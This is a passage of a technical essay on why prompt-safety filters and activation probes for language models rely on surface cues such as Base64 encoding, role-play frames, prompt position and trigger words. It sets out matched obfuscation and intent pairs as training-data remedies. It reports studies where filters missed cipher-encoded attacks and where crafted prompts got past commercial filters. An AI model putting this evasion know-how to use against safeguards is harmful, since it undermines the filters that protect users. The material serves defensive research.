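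It is less clear which part of the wording mattered. Wang and colleagues blame "instructional patterns", the typical phrasing of harmful requests. But swapping words for similar-sounding ones can also produce odd wording, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", an example from their instructions to GPT-4o. Paraphrasing probably removed such oddities too, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of changing the instructional patterns.

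Individual words also affected the probes' results. Wang and colleagues tested the probes on the harmless part of the XSTest benchmark, which consists of innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions.

The harmless training prompts in these experiments seldom resembled an attack, so the probes never had to learn the difference between making a bomb and making bread. Wang and colleagues argue that superficial learning is inherent in probing, because logistic regression and a small neural network did no better than their original classifier, scoring 23% to 30% on cleaned prompts. But all three learned from the same easy data, and no experiment added cleaned prompts to the training set, so the results are just as consistent with a fault in the data as with a fault in probing.

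Kale and Vishwanath made similar comparisons for agents, using two kinds of harmless case:

- A clean twin is the same moment in the same task, without the injected text.
- A look-alike has the same formatted block as the attack, but with a harmless notice inside.

They trained probes in the standard way on six open models, using only conversations that contained an attack somewhere. At a threshold of 0.5, in applications the training data covered, the probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes. The probes also flagged 90% of cases where the added text was an innocent instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

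The same probes also detected something about the attacks. When Kale and Vishwanath compared real attacks with their clean twins, the probes' median AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for a baseline that used only position and length. A probe can thus respond to content and still raise many false alarms because of a cue. A stricter threshold, which flagged 1% of normal traffic, reduced the share of look-alikes flagged from nearly all to 22%.

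Kale and Vishwanath found the same problem in probes and in a simple text classifier they trained, which weighs the words in whatever the agent has just read. With the standard training data, the classifier flagged 81% of the look-alikes.

Li, Fan and Zhuang applied the same idea to images. Their probe read the activations of a model that processes screenshots, and it separated screenshots with a malicious banner from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's text with gibberish, keeping the same place and font. The probe could not reliably distinguish the malicious banners from the gibberish ones, as the 95% confidence interval for its AUC included 0.5. The test used only 20 browsing sessions, so the probe may still have been able to distinguish them moderately well.

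### Changing one feature of a harmless prompt

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used only harmless prompts and tried to vary one feature at a time: the position of a request, the presence of words common in attacks, or the topic. They tested five separate filters and two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, that fine-tune a language model to ignore injected instructions.

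The position test covered only the fine-tuned models. In their training data, the attack often comes late in the prompt, so a model might learn to treat whatever comes last as an attack. Li, Yu and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the model gave no usable answer to each. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Mistral with SecAlign failed to answer 1.1% of first questions and 89.6% of second ones. With StruQ, the figures were 2.4% and 62.2%.

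Llama 3 with StruQ showed a similar jump, from 6.0% to 90.0%, but that result is harder to interpret because the second question in the Llama prompts was in a separate input field. StruQ trains models to give such fields less authority than the instructions, so leaving that question unanswered may be partly intended behaviour. The effect of position is clearer for Mistral, because its prompts had both questions in the same block of instructions. In a follow-up with five questions per prompt, the original Mistral model kept responding at every position, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

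For the word test, Li, Yu and colleagues used 113 harmless prompts from the NotInject benchmark, each containing three words that are common in attacks. They compared false alarms on these prompts with false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts, then removed the three words and tested again.

| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts flagged after removing the words |
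|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns of figures are the best evidence of the trigger words' effect, because they compare the same prompts with and without the words. In that comparison, the words account for 30 points of ProtectAIv2's false alarms but only 11 of LakeraGuard's. Something else about these prompts must set off LakeraGuard, and the experiment does not identify it. The paper emphasises the larger gap between the first two columns, which is 40 points for ProtectAIv2 and 49 for LakeraGuard, but those columns describe different prompts, which may differ in more than the trigger words. The Deepset filter flags most harmless prompts with or without the trigger words.

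Deleting three words can also leave a sentence incomplete or change its meaning. A good control would insert neutral words of similar length. The paper describes a control that used random technical terms and reports that these terms did not increase refusals, but it gives no numbers.

The topic test is the weakest of the three. Li, Yu and colleagues expected defended models to do worse on subjects missing from their training data, and they measured accuracy on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. Mistral's average fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign. However, the researchers did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Three of the four averages for defended models match those from the two-question test, so the losses may be due to the position of the questions rather than their topic.

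### Are the labels to blame?

A detector's results can collapse even when the harmful prompts stay the same. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) studied a score that needs no trained classifier. They used a middle layer of a language model to estimate, at each token, how uncertain the model was about the next token. The score measures how consistently this uncertainty falls (or, for some models, rises) over the prompt.

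The signal separated three collections of harmful prompts from everyday chat requests and WildJailbreak's harmless prompts with an average AUC of 0.941 for Llama, 0.941 for Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma. When the same harmful prompts were compared with JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful requests in topic and phrasing, the averages fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436. All three are below 0.5, so the signal now ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones more often than not.

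Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects a prompt's structure rather than its harmfulness. But some of the prompts that JailbreakBench labels harmless are debatable. One asks for an email that prompts a user for login credentials, which could be a routine company message or a phishing attempt. A filter that flags it may be applying a stricter policy.

Probes may do badly on new datasets because each dataset defines harm differently, rather than because the probes rely on surface cues. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of filters from the makers of the Qwen models, finds that safety policies vary between public datasets, and more so for prompts than for answers. The filters have a third label, "controversial", for cases on which reasonable policies differ.

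*GLiGuard* (2026) reports that another fine-tuned filter flagged harmless prompts that used "charge", "punish" or "burn it down" innocently or as figures of speech. These would still be errors under a different policy. But for many of the filter's other apparent errors, the benchmark's label was ambiguous or arguably wrong, so its real false-alarm rate is probably lower than measured.

Differences in definition probably explain some of the losses in leave-one-dataset-out testing. They are a poor explanation for Wang and colleagues' results on AdvBench and HarmBench, where there is little disagreement about the labels. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether these prompts were harmful, the models said yes to between 96.5% and 99.8% of them. Probes on the same models' activations caught fewer than half. (The models did not have to judge the cleaned prompts,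 so it is unknown whether asking directly would have avoided those false alarms.)

The objection is even weaker against the results on cleaned prompts. Those prompts came from the same collections as the harmful training examples, and a cleaned request, such as how to make bread, wouldn't violate any sensible policy. GPT-4o may still not have removed the harm every time, since Wang and colleagues report no human check.

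As long as the paraphrases kept the meaning, what the probes flagged depended on wording, whether or not the cleaned prompts were still harmful. If many were, the probes were right to flag them, but they then missed harmful requests because the phrasing changed, since they passed at least 82.7% of the paraphrases. If the cleaned prompts were harmless, the probes flagged innocent requests because of their phrasing.

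## Obfuscating both classes: how the control is built

Matched obfuscation applies the same obfuscations, at the same rates, to harmful and harmless training prompts. For example, the developer encodes some cake recipes in Base64 as well as some weapons questions, and gives some homework questions the role-play frame that jailbreaks use. The filter can still notice style, but style doesn't help it predict the label, because a disguised prompt in the training set is no more likely to be harmful than a plain one.

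### What equal rates do to the formula

The style term in the log-odds formula is zero when a surface form s is equally common in both classes. If that holds for every surface form, the formula shrinks to

log [P(harmful | c, s) / P(harmless | c, s)]
= log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)]
+ log [P(c | harmful) / P(c | harmless)]

and the ideal score depends only on the content c and the proportions of the two classes.

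The earlier training set had 10,000 prompts of each kind, with 6,000 of the harmful ones encoded but only 60 of the harmless ones. Suppose the developer encodes another 5,940 harmless prompts.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Plain | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The rule "flag if encoded" now classifies 6,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless prompts correctly. Its accuracy falls from 79.7% to 50%, no better than chance. The content of the encoded cake recipe is 50 times more typical of harmless prompts than of harmful ones, so the odds that it is harmful are now 1 to 50, and its score falls from 0.67 to 0.02.

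Obfuscating both classes at equal rates also helps the filter miss fewer harmful prompts. Previously, the filter counted plain text as evidence of harmlessness, which lowered the score of one suspicious plain prompt from 0.67 to 0.45. With equal rates, the prompt scores 0.67 again, so the filter flags it at a threshold of 0.5.

Matching also increases how much a filter can lower its average penalty by learning to read encoded text. The penalty starts at 0.69, and noticing the encoding no longer reduces it. Learning to judge plain prompts perfectly lowers it to 0.42, all of which comes from encoded prompts. In the lopsided set, only 0.017 was left at that stage, so learning to read encoded text can now reduce the penalty by about 25 times as much. A filter too small to decode Base64 still can't achieve that reduction, so matching removes its shortcut but doesn't teach it to judge encoded prompts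 correctly.

Harmful and harmless prompts have to be encoded at the same rate, which equal counts don't achieve when the classes differ in size. Suppose there are 10,000 harmful and 30,000 harmless prompts, and the developer encodes 6,000 of each. The rates are then 60% and 20%, a likelihood ratio of 3. Half of the encoded prompts are harmful, compared with one in seven of the plain ones, so encoding still helps to predict the label.

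Equal overall rates can also hide differences between topics. In the earlier example, attackers encoded 90% of their weapons prompts and 30% of the rest. If the developer encodes 60% of harmless prompts on every topic, the overall rates match, but the likelihood ratio is 1.5 for weapons and 0.5 for everything else. The style term vanishes only if P(s | c, harmful) = P(s | c, harmless) for every content c and surface form s.

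### Building the training set

A developer who writes the training prompts from scratch can proceed as follows:

1. Write the prompts in plain text and label them.
2. List the obfuscations that attackers are likely to use, and write one program or set of instructions for each, to use on both classes.
3. Draw lots to decide which prompts get which obfuscation, without regard to label or topic.
4. Cross the obfuscations with one another in a grid, so that both classes also contain combinations such as an encoded story.
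5. Count the harmful and harmless prompts in every cell of the grid, and fill the gaps.
6. Put all versions of a prompt in the same part of the data, either training or testing.
7. Keep some obfuscations out of training, and use them to test the filter on both classes.

Labelling comes before obfuscation so that each disguised version can inherit the label of its plain original, and nobody has to judge a string of Base64. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) follow this order to generate role-play examples in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, a report on a small filter for Russian and English. They decide whether a message will be harmful or harmless, have a language model write it, and only then add a role-play wrapper. Of their 84 wrappers, 78 occur with both labels. The other six occur with only one, so a filter could still use them as shortcuts.

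Collected attacks are already disguised, so the developer can't randomly choose which ones to encode. The developer can instead encode harmless prompts at the same rate, or decode some of the attacks to lower the rate. Any rate shared by both classes gives a likelihood ratio of 1, so a developer who doesn't want 60% of the data to be in Base64 could use 5% in each class. The filter would then have fewer encoded examples to learn from.

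The grid matters because two obfuscations can each be matched across the classes while their combination reveals the label. Suppose half of each class is in Base64 and half of each class is role-play, but every harmful prompt has both or neither, while every harmless prompt has exactly one. Base64 and role-play each have a likelihood ratio of 1, yet the rule "flag if both or neither" labels every prompt correctly. A 2 × 2 grid for each class would show the problem, since two of its four cells would be empty.

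The number of cells in a grid grows quickly, and random assignment is unreliable in small cells. If each class has 10,000 prompts and each prompt has a 60% chance of being encoded, the likelihood ratio will nearly always fall between 0.97 and 1.03. But in a cell with 20 prompts from each class and a 50% chance of encoding, one class will have at least one and a half times as many encoded prompts as the other about a quarter of the time. It is safer to shuffle the prompts within each topic and label, then encode exactly half of them.

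Keeping all versions of a prompt on the same side of the train-test split prevents a form of leakage that ordinary checks miss. Oblakov and colleagues searched their training data for runs of words that also appeared in their test sets, but they point out that this method can't detect a test prompt that has been translated or obfuscated. A cake recipe and its Base64 version, for example, share no words. The developer therefore has to record which original each prompt came from, and split the originals between training and test sets before making the variants.

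Testing on held-out obfuscations shows whether the filter has learned something more general than the specific obfuscations in its training data. Oblakov and colleagues train on eight character-level changes, such as random capitals, symbols inserted into words, and Russian typed with the keyboard set to English. They test on five of these and on three new changes (all lower case, all capitals, and informal rewriting). Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques and transformations that they had not used in training. Because those attempts are all harmful, they can be used to measure only misses. Oblakov and colleagues apply their held-out changes to both harmful and harmless prompts, so they can also count false alarms.

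A test can accidentally use a disguise that the filter never saw in training. Oblakov and colleagues found that an early training version of their keyboard cipher treated a few letters differently from the test version, and their filter had missed most of the harmful prompts written in the test version. Using the same program for training and testing avoids this mismatch. Using the same program for harmful and harmless prompts also prevents small differences between cipher versions from revealing which prompts are harmful.

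### Four ways to change the data

Matched obfuscation is one of several ways to choose training examples, and the others solve different problems. The table starts from a burglar's question, "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key while they are away?" A locksmith's apprentice might ask, "How do I open a customer's front door when they have lost the key?"

| Design | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | What still predicts the label |
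|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided obfuscation | Burglar's question, often in Base64 | "How do I bake a cake?" in plain text | Encoding and wording |
| Adding ordinary harmless prompts | Burglar's question, often in Base64 | The cake question and many other everyday questions, in plain text | Encoding and wording |
| Matched obfuscation | Burglar's question, half the time in Base64 | The cake question, half the time in Base64 | Wording |
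| Intent pairs | Burglar's question, often in Base64 | Apprentice's question, in plain text | Encoding |
| Intent pairs with matched obfuscation | Burglar's question, half the time in Base64 | Apprentice's question, half the time in Base64 | What the user wants |

Developers can easily make the mistake of obfuscating only harmful prompts, because training on disguised attacks is the obvious way to catch them. The training data for an early version of HaloGuard included translations of only the harmful prompts, and the filter learned to flag harmless sentences in Chinese.

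Adding ordinary harmless prompts can teach a filter that most people ask about everyday things, but it doesn't change the proportion of encoded prompts that are harmful. If the developer adds 10,000 plain harmless prompts to the original lopsided set, the 6,060 encoded prompts are still 99% harmful. The likelihood ratio doubles to 200 because the share of harmless prompts that are encoded halves. The prior odds of harm also halve, so the two changes cancel out for encoded prompts, and the added prompts do nothing to prevent a false alarm on the encoded recipe.

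Matched obfuscation controls for style but not vocabulary. A filter trained on the prompts in the table could still learn to flag any mention of doors, keys or neighbours, just as the probes in earlier experiments flagged harmless questions that contained alarming words. Intent pairs control for vocabulary by matching a harmful prompt with a harmless one that shares its topic and wording but differs in what the user wants. If both prompts ask about opening a front door without a key, for example, the filter can't use those words to tell them apart. Intent pairs alone don't stop a filter from learning to flag Base64 if only the harmful prompts are encoded.

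### Where intent pairs come from

Researchers first developed this idea for language tasks other than safety. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people revise texts such as film reviews so that the correct label flipped while most of the text stayed the same. Classifiers trained on the originals did badly on the revised versions, and those trained on the revised versions did badly on the originals. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made small edits to test examples that changed the correct label. A model that relied on a cue the edit didn't change would give the same answer to both versions and get one of them wrong.

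*HaloGuard 1.0* cites both papers and builds its training data around such pairs. Its developers first wrote a constitution of 46 policies, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists words that dangerous and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate requests most easily mistaken for dangerous ones. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the legitimate requests include analysing a fire investigation report. A language model then writes a harmful prompt and its harmless twin in a single call, with the same tone and similar vocabulary. The source data contain 155,769 harmless twins.

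Each twin approaches its topic from one of nine legitimate angles: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, and etymological. Its description names four to six real laws, cases, agencies or incidents, and forbids operational detail so that the harmless prompt can't end up asking for instructions. The software won't build the dataset if a harmful subcategory has no twin.

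These pairs are looser than those of Kaushik and colleagues because HaloGuard's developers deliberately avoid minimal edits, so that each harmless prompt looks like something a person might really send. As a result, a harmless prompt can differ from its harmful counterpart in more than intent. A scholarly question about the history of arson law, for example, may have a recognisable style, and a filter could learn to treat that style as a sign of harmlessness. Few of the nine angles fit someone with a practical but innocent question, such as the locksmith's apprentice. The dataset also has other harmless prompts close to each policy, including violent figures of speech such as "kill it in the market", which should reduce the risk that the filter relies on style.

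### Disguises on both sides

An earlier dataset already put disguised harmless prompts beside disguised harmful ones. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations with chatbots and used them to make WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 prompts with model-written answers. The prompts fall into four cells:

- Plain harmful prompts ask for something dangerous directly.
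- Plain harmless prompts often resemble dangerous ones in topic or vocabulary.
- Adversarial harmful prompts wrap a dangerous request in jailbreak tactics.
- Adversarial harmless prompts use the same kinds of tactic around a harmless request.

Each class has about 50,000 plain prompts and about 80,000 adversarial ones, so a little over 60% of the prompts in each class use jailbreak tactics. The overall likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. An individual tactic, such as a particular role-play frame, could still be more common among the harmful prompts. The tactics also mostly concern framing and persuasion, so the four cells offer little protection against an encoding shortcut.

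*HaloGuard 1.0* extends the approach to encodings and formats. It applies the same wrappers to both sides of a pair so that "the wrapper itself carries no label signal". The wrappers come in two families.

Attack-pattern overlays are reformulations written by a language model. They use more than 60 patterns, including role-play, claims of authority, research pretexts, stories, flattery, and requests split into pieces. The source data contain 74,419 records with at least one overlay. The model writes each prompt from scratch instead of adding a frame to an existing text, so two prompts with the same pattern can differ in many details.

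Deterministic transforms are programs that always turn the same input into the same output. They include Base64, hexadecimal, letter shifts, JSON, XML, code blocks, look-alike characters, odd spacing, changed capitals and reversed text. They appear in 210,396 records. The developers say they use these transforms to familiarize the filter with common disguises and don't expect it to learn decoding in general.

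The two larger totals both include 25,558 records that carry an overlay and a transform, such as an encoded role-play. HaloGuard's developers cross attack pattern, transform and framing in a grid for each subcategory, and they generate more prompts for cells that have few. The multilingual data use 31 transforms. If the English data use the same ones, 60 overlays and 31 transforms give 1,860 combinations, with an average of about 14 records each across both labels and all topics. No filter could learn much from a single cell, so the design depends on the filter generalising across cells.

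The developers also divide the data by concept, so a prompt, its twin, and all their disguised versions and translations go into the same set, whether training, evaluation or test. If a harmful prompt were in the training data and its twin in the test data, the filter might do well or badly on the twin just because it had been trained on the same topic. A fixed calculation on the concept's identifier assigns each group to a set, so anyone with the same list and settings would get the same division.

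### How equal the published rates are

HaloGuard's counts of overlays and transforms combine harmful and harmless records, and the final dataset doesn't keep the tags needed to separate them. An outsider therefore can't compare how often Base64 or role-play appears in each class.

One reason for doubt is that wrapping equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't wrap them at equal rates. The final dataset has 440,545 harmful prompts and 818,906 harmless ones. If the developers wrapped only pairs, and always wrapped both halves, half of the wrapped prompts would be harmful, compared with 35% of the whole dataset. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.9. To bring it down to 1, the developers would also have to wrap many of the harmless prompts that have no harmful partner.

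The other reason is an example in the constitution. The policy on violence specifies direct requests, role-play and hypotheticals for arson prompts, but only direct requests for the neighbouring harmless topic, violent metaphors in business. HaloGuard has a separate category of harmless prompts with role-play, claims of authority and pretexts, which may compensate for this, but nobody outside the project can tell without counts by label.

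*HaloGuard 1.0* does publish these figures for language. The developers translate harmful prompts together with their harmless twins, and the final dataset covers 46 languages. Translated harmful prompts make up 18.0% of the dataset and translated harmless ones 44.7%. That works out to about 51% of all harmful prompts and 69% of all harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.75, so being in a language other than English is weak evidence that a prompt in this dataset is harmless. The imbalance is far smaller than in the Base64 example, where the ratio was 100, and it is in the opposite direction.

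Part of that imbalance arises because the models that translate the prompts refuse some of the harmful ones, typically 5% to 20% in each language, so the harmful class shrinks after the developers have balanced it. HaloGuard's report describes the classes as roughly equal within each language, but its table shows a harmful share of 25% to 36% in the non-English groups, compared with 45% in English. A developer who checks only the plan, and not the finished dataset, would miss such differences.

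The figures from Oblakov and colleagues allow a similar check. Their filter judges both users' requests and models' answers, and the developers applied eight character-level changes to both harmful and harmless examples. Among the requests that they obfuscated or generated as attacks, there are about 0.81 harmful ones for every harmless one, compared with 0.72 among requests in the whole training set. Dividing these gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which is close to a match. For answers, the figures are 1.68 and 0.70, and the ratio is 2.4. So an altered answer is noticeably more likely to be harmful than an unaltered one, even though the design applies every change to both labels.

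The ratio for requests may also look better than it is, because it covers only material that the developers added in their own augmentation stage. Across the whole training set, 19,398 examples put a harmful request inside a jailbreak template from an attack toolkit. The developers pair some attack requests with harmless rewrites, 4,579 in all, but they don't report whether these rewrites use the same templates. If no harmless prompt uses these templates, each one perfectly predicts harm in the training data.

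### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also train on altered examples of both classes, but much less is public about how well the two classes match. Sharma and colleagues generate requests and answers from their written lists of harmful and harmless topics, and use another model to remove accidental refusals. They then apply "transformations", which include the translation, paraphrasing and jailbreak techniques mentioned earlier, changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and combinations of several methods.

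Some of the harmless topics for the chemical-weapons filter control for wording. One harmful topic is developing "targeting or release systems for the weapon", and one harmless topic is developing release systems for a computer program. The harmful list also includes purification and scaling up production, while the harmless list includes purifying natural gas and scaling up agricultural production. These harmless topics keep a filter from treating words like "purification" as proof of a weapons project, but they don't form intent pairs with the harmful ones, since the subject changes along with the purpose. The harmless list also includes crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such as making counterfeit money, because this filter only needs to detect chemical-weapons content.

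Two passages suggest that the transformations were applied to both classes. Sharma and colleagues say the training data for their prototype included "synthetically augmented positive and negative examples", where positive means harmful. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe an early version of the training set of about 70,000 prompts, split evenly between attempts to get help with biological weapons and harmless examples. They say they modified "these examples" with transformations including jailbreak templates, different languages, ciphers and pre-fills, which supply the opening words of the model's answer. "These examples" probably includes the harmless prompts.

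Neither passage shows that they augmented both classes at the same rates. A developer could put 60% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones into ciphers, and both descriptions would still be accurate. The appendices to Sharma and colleagues' paper describe the topics, training and automated attacks in detail, but don't break down the transformations by class. Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details to protect the system. A full list of transformations would show attackers which disguises the filter was trained on, but publishing the ratio between classes for each transformation, without naming the transformation, would reveal much less.

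The appendices describe one part of the data in which the classes clearly differed in form. For the prototype, a language model generated long attacks, often spread over several turns of a conversation, and the developers kept those that worked. To balance them, they added almost as many harmless conversations about dangerous subjects, with questions such as "What is sarin gas?" This balanced the counts and topics, but the harmless questions were plain, so an elaborate format would still be a sign of harm. The effect was probably small, because this material generally made up less than 2% of the training examples when the developers used it. They left it out of the later chemical-weapons filter because the harmless examples were so close to the forbidden topics that they added noise to the training data.

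Anthropic did not want some surface forms to be matched across the harmful and harmless classes. Under its built-in instructions, the chemical-weapons input filter must flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the content, and any conversation too obfuscated for the filter to determine its subject. A Base64 cake recipe therefore counts as harmful only if the filter can't decode it. Teaching a cipher is part of what the filter is supposed to detect, so it isn't a shortcut, and labeling half of those prompts harmless would contradict the policy.

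Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used the same method to make synthetic training data for their newer classifiers, so the question of rates applies to those classifiers too.

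## What must hold for matching to remove a shortcut

Equal rates alone don't guarantee that a filter will judge what a prompt asks for. The full argument for matched obfuscation has five premises:

1. On every topic, each combination of disguises is equally common among harmful and harmless training prompts.
2. The filter can read the disguised prompts.
3. Apart from the disguises, only content separates the two classes.
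4. The tools that apply the disguises, and all later checks on the data, treat both classes alike.
5. The disguises that people use after release resemble the ones in training.

If all five premises hold, the filter can do well only by judging content. Premises 1 to 4 make content the only useful signal in the training data, and premise 5 extends this to the prompts the filter receives later. "Content" here includes vocabulary, which only intent pairs control for.

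### Premise 1: every combination matches

The earlier dataset has 10,000 harmful prompts, each with both Base64 and role-play or neither, and 10,000 harmless prompts, each with exactly one of the two.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 and role-play | 5,000 | 0 |
| Base64 only | 0 | 5,000 |
| Role-play only | 0 | 5,000 |
| Neither | 5,000 | 0 |

Each disguise has a style term of zero, but the style term for the combination is infinite.

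A milder version of this dataset could easily arise by accident. Jailbreak writers often combine disguises, while a developer's script might give each harmless prompt only one. Suppose 40% of harmful prompts have both disguises, 40% have neither and 20% have one, while 10% of harmless prompts have both, 10% have neither and 80% have one. If the single disguises are split evenly between Base64 and role-play, each still appears in half of the prompts in each class. Yet the rule "flag if both or neither" classifies 80% of prompts correctly.

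*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a similar example with four film-review phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the word pairs. It will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

A shortcut can remain even when every pair of disguises is matched across harmful and harmless prompts. For example, with translation as a third disguise, harmful prompts might always have an even number of the three and harmless prompts an odd number. If the possible combinations are equally common within each class, each disguise appears in half of the prompts in both classes and each pair in a quarter, but a filter can still infer the label by counting the disguises. Only full crossing, with every combination equally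 common in both classes, rules out all such patterns.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) studies probes that are supposed to detect when someone is testing a language model. Test questions usually have a rigid format and everyday requests a casual one, so a probe might detect only the format. The study therefore uses four groups of prompts, one for each combination of purpose (test or everyday request) and format (rigid or casual).

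Schwartz and Stanovsky raise a general objection to balancing. If a developer balanced every possible combination of words, each text would appear equally often with each label, and a model would have nothing to learn from. They leave open whether any dataset can remove all the misleading patterns and keep the useful ones.

A developer can apply an encoding such as Base64 equally to harmful and harmless prompts without removing any difference in what the prompts ask for. Base64 is reversible and leaves the label unchanged, so this holds even when it is combined with other disguises. Tone and word choice are harder to match, because changing them can change the request. A developer who made the word "poison" equally common in harmful and harmless prompts would also remove some real evidence of danger.

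### Premise 2: the filter can read the disguise

Suppose a filter can't decode Base64 and trains on the matched set, which has 6,000 encoded prompts in each class. If the encoded strings give it no other clue, its best strategy is to give them all the same score, equal to the share that are harmful. That share is 0.5 here, and it would be 0.35 if the encoded prompts had the same harmful share as HaloGuard's data. The filter will flag either all encoded prompts or none, whatever the threshold.

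Before matching, the same filter gave every encoded prompt a score of 0.99. In the service with a million prompts a day, it would have caught all 60 encoded attacks and blocked about 6,000 harmless encoded prompts. After matching, a threshold of 0.6 lets all of these prompts through, which removes the false alarms but misses 60 of the day's 100 harmful prompts. The filter still can't tell harmful encoded prompts from harmless ones, so an attacker benefits from the change as much as the cook does.

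Existing filters often let ciphers through. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the open filters Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, each in 19 encodings. In genuine ciphers, neither filter blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts. The language model underlying Llama Guard 3 could not decode 12 of the 19 encodings, and the one underlying WildGuard could not decode 14.

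The experiment doesn't establish whether the filters could read the ciphers. Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained a probe on each filter's activations for plain prompts and applied it to the encoded ones. For ciphers, the probe did not reliably detect the content. The filter might still have represented the content in a way that a simple probe can't detect, so they report these cases as unmeasured.

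The same study shows that a filter may pick up signs of harm in a disguised prompt and still pass it. When invisible characters separated the letters, the probe found signs of harm in about 8 of every 100 harmful prompts that Llama Guard nevertheless passed, and in about 7 for WildGuard. More training on labelled examples could teach a filter to act on information it already extracts, but can't help when the filter never extracts that information.

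A large filter may well learn to decode Base64 through matched training, which strongly favors decoding. But the attacker chooses the disguise, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Fairoze and colleagues (2026) that no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate all attacks from all harmless prompts. Fairoze and colleagues also built prompts that the protected model can decipher but a limited filter can't, and used them to get past four commercial systems and fourteen open filters.

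A better approach is to handle unreadable prompts separately. The application could send them to a stronger classifier or ask the user to clarify, much as Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend that models abstain when they lack context. The developer would need a separate detector for unreadable text, because the filter's score can't distinguish it from an ambiguous request in plain text, which may also score 0.5.

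### Premise 3: nothing else separates the classes

Obfuscating both harmful and harmless prompts often preserves existing differences between them, such as length. Base64 turns every three characters into four, so a 90-character harmful prompt becomes 120 characters long and a 60-character harmless one becomes 80. A filter that separated the plain prompts with a cutoff of 75 characters could separate the encoded ones with a cutoff of 100.

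The harmful and harmless prompts in Zhang, Feng and colleagues' study were on the same topics and had the same encodings, but they differed in length, which affected the probes. By an ordinary statistical test, the probes seemed to detect harm in 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. When the researchers compared the results with chance among prompts of similar length, the numbers fell to 6 and 7.

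Writing habits also survive. Let d be the disguise and t all the other traces in a prompt, such as its length, tone and the habits of whoever wrote it. The style term then has two parts:

log [P(d, t | harmful) / P(d, t | harmless)]
= log [P(d | harmful) / P(d | harmless)]
+ log [P(t | d, harmful) / P(t | d, harmless)]

Matching the disguises makes the first part zero and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose one language model writes all the harmful prompts, another writes all the harmless ones, and the developer translates half of each set. If a filter can identify which model wrote a translated prompt with 90% accuracy for both models, the first model's style has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

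A figure of 90% is realistic, at least for longer texts. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell which of five chatbots had written an answer. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifiers were right 97.1% of the time on the original answers, 91.4% after another model had paraphrased them, 91.8% after translation into Chinese, and 58.1% after summarising. Prompts are usually shorter than answers and give fewer clues.

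Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier for each kind of rewriting, so their results don't show that a classifier trained on English could recognise the same models in Chinese. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) notes that such recognition does not always carry over between languages. But a filter trained on obfuscated prompts, like the retrained classifiers, can learn what each source looks like under each kind of obfuscation.

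Crossing format with purpose can also fail to remove a shortcut if the groups of prompts come from different sources. Devbunova took the formal test questions from academic benchmarks, the casual everyday requests from a collection of real chats, and the casual test questions from a dialogue dataset. Format and purpose no longer go together, but a probe might still recognise each of these groups by its source.

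The obvious remedy is to write both classes the same way. HaloGuard's language model gives both halves of an intent pair the length, tone and vocabulary of a real prompt. *HaloGuard 1.0* also describes target lengths, which the developers adjusted because the model tended to exceed them, and a second rewriting step that makes some prompts sound more human. These steps should make the source much less informative, but a single model may still write harmful and harmless requests in different styles.

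A developer can check whether style still predicts the label by removing the content and testing a classifier on what remains. Sun and colleagues used a similar test to identify which chatbot wrote an answer. They replaced every word with "xxx", keeping only formatting such as headings, bold text and bullet points, and their classifier still identified the right chatbot 73.1% of the time. If a classifier can predict harm from prompts stripped in this way, a safety filter can use the same cues.

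### Premise 4: the tools treat both classes alike

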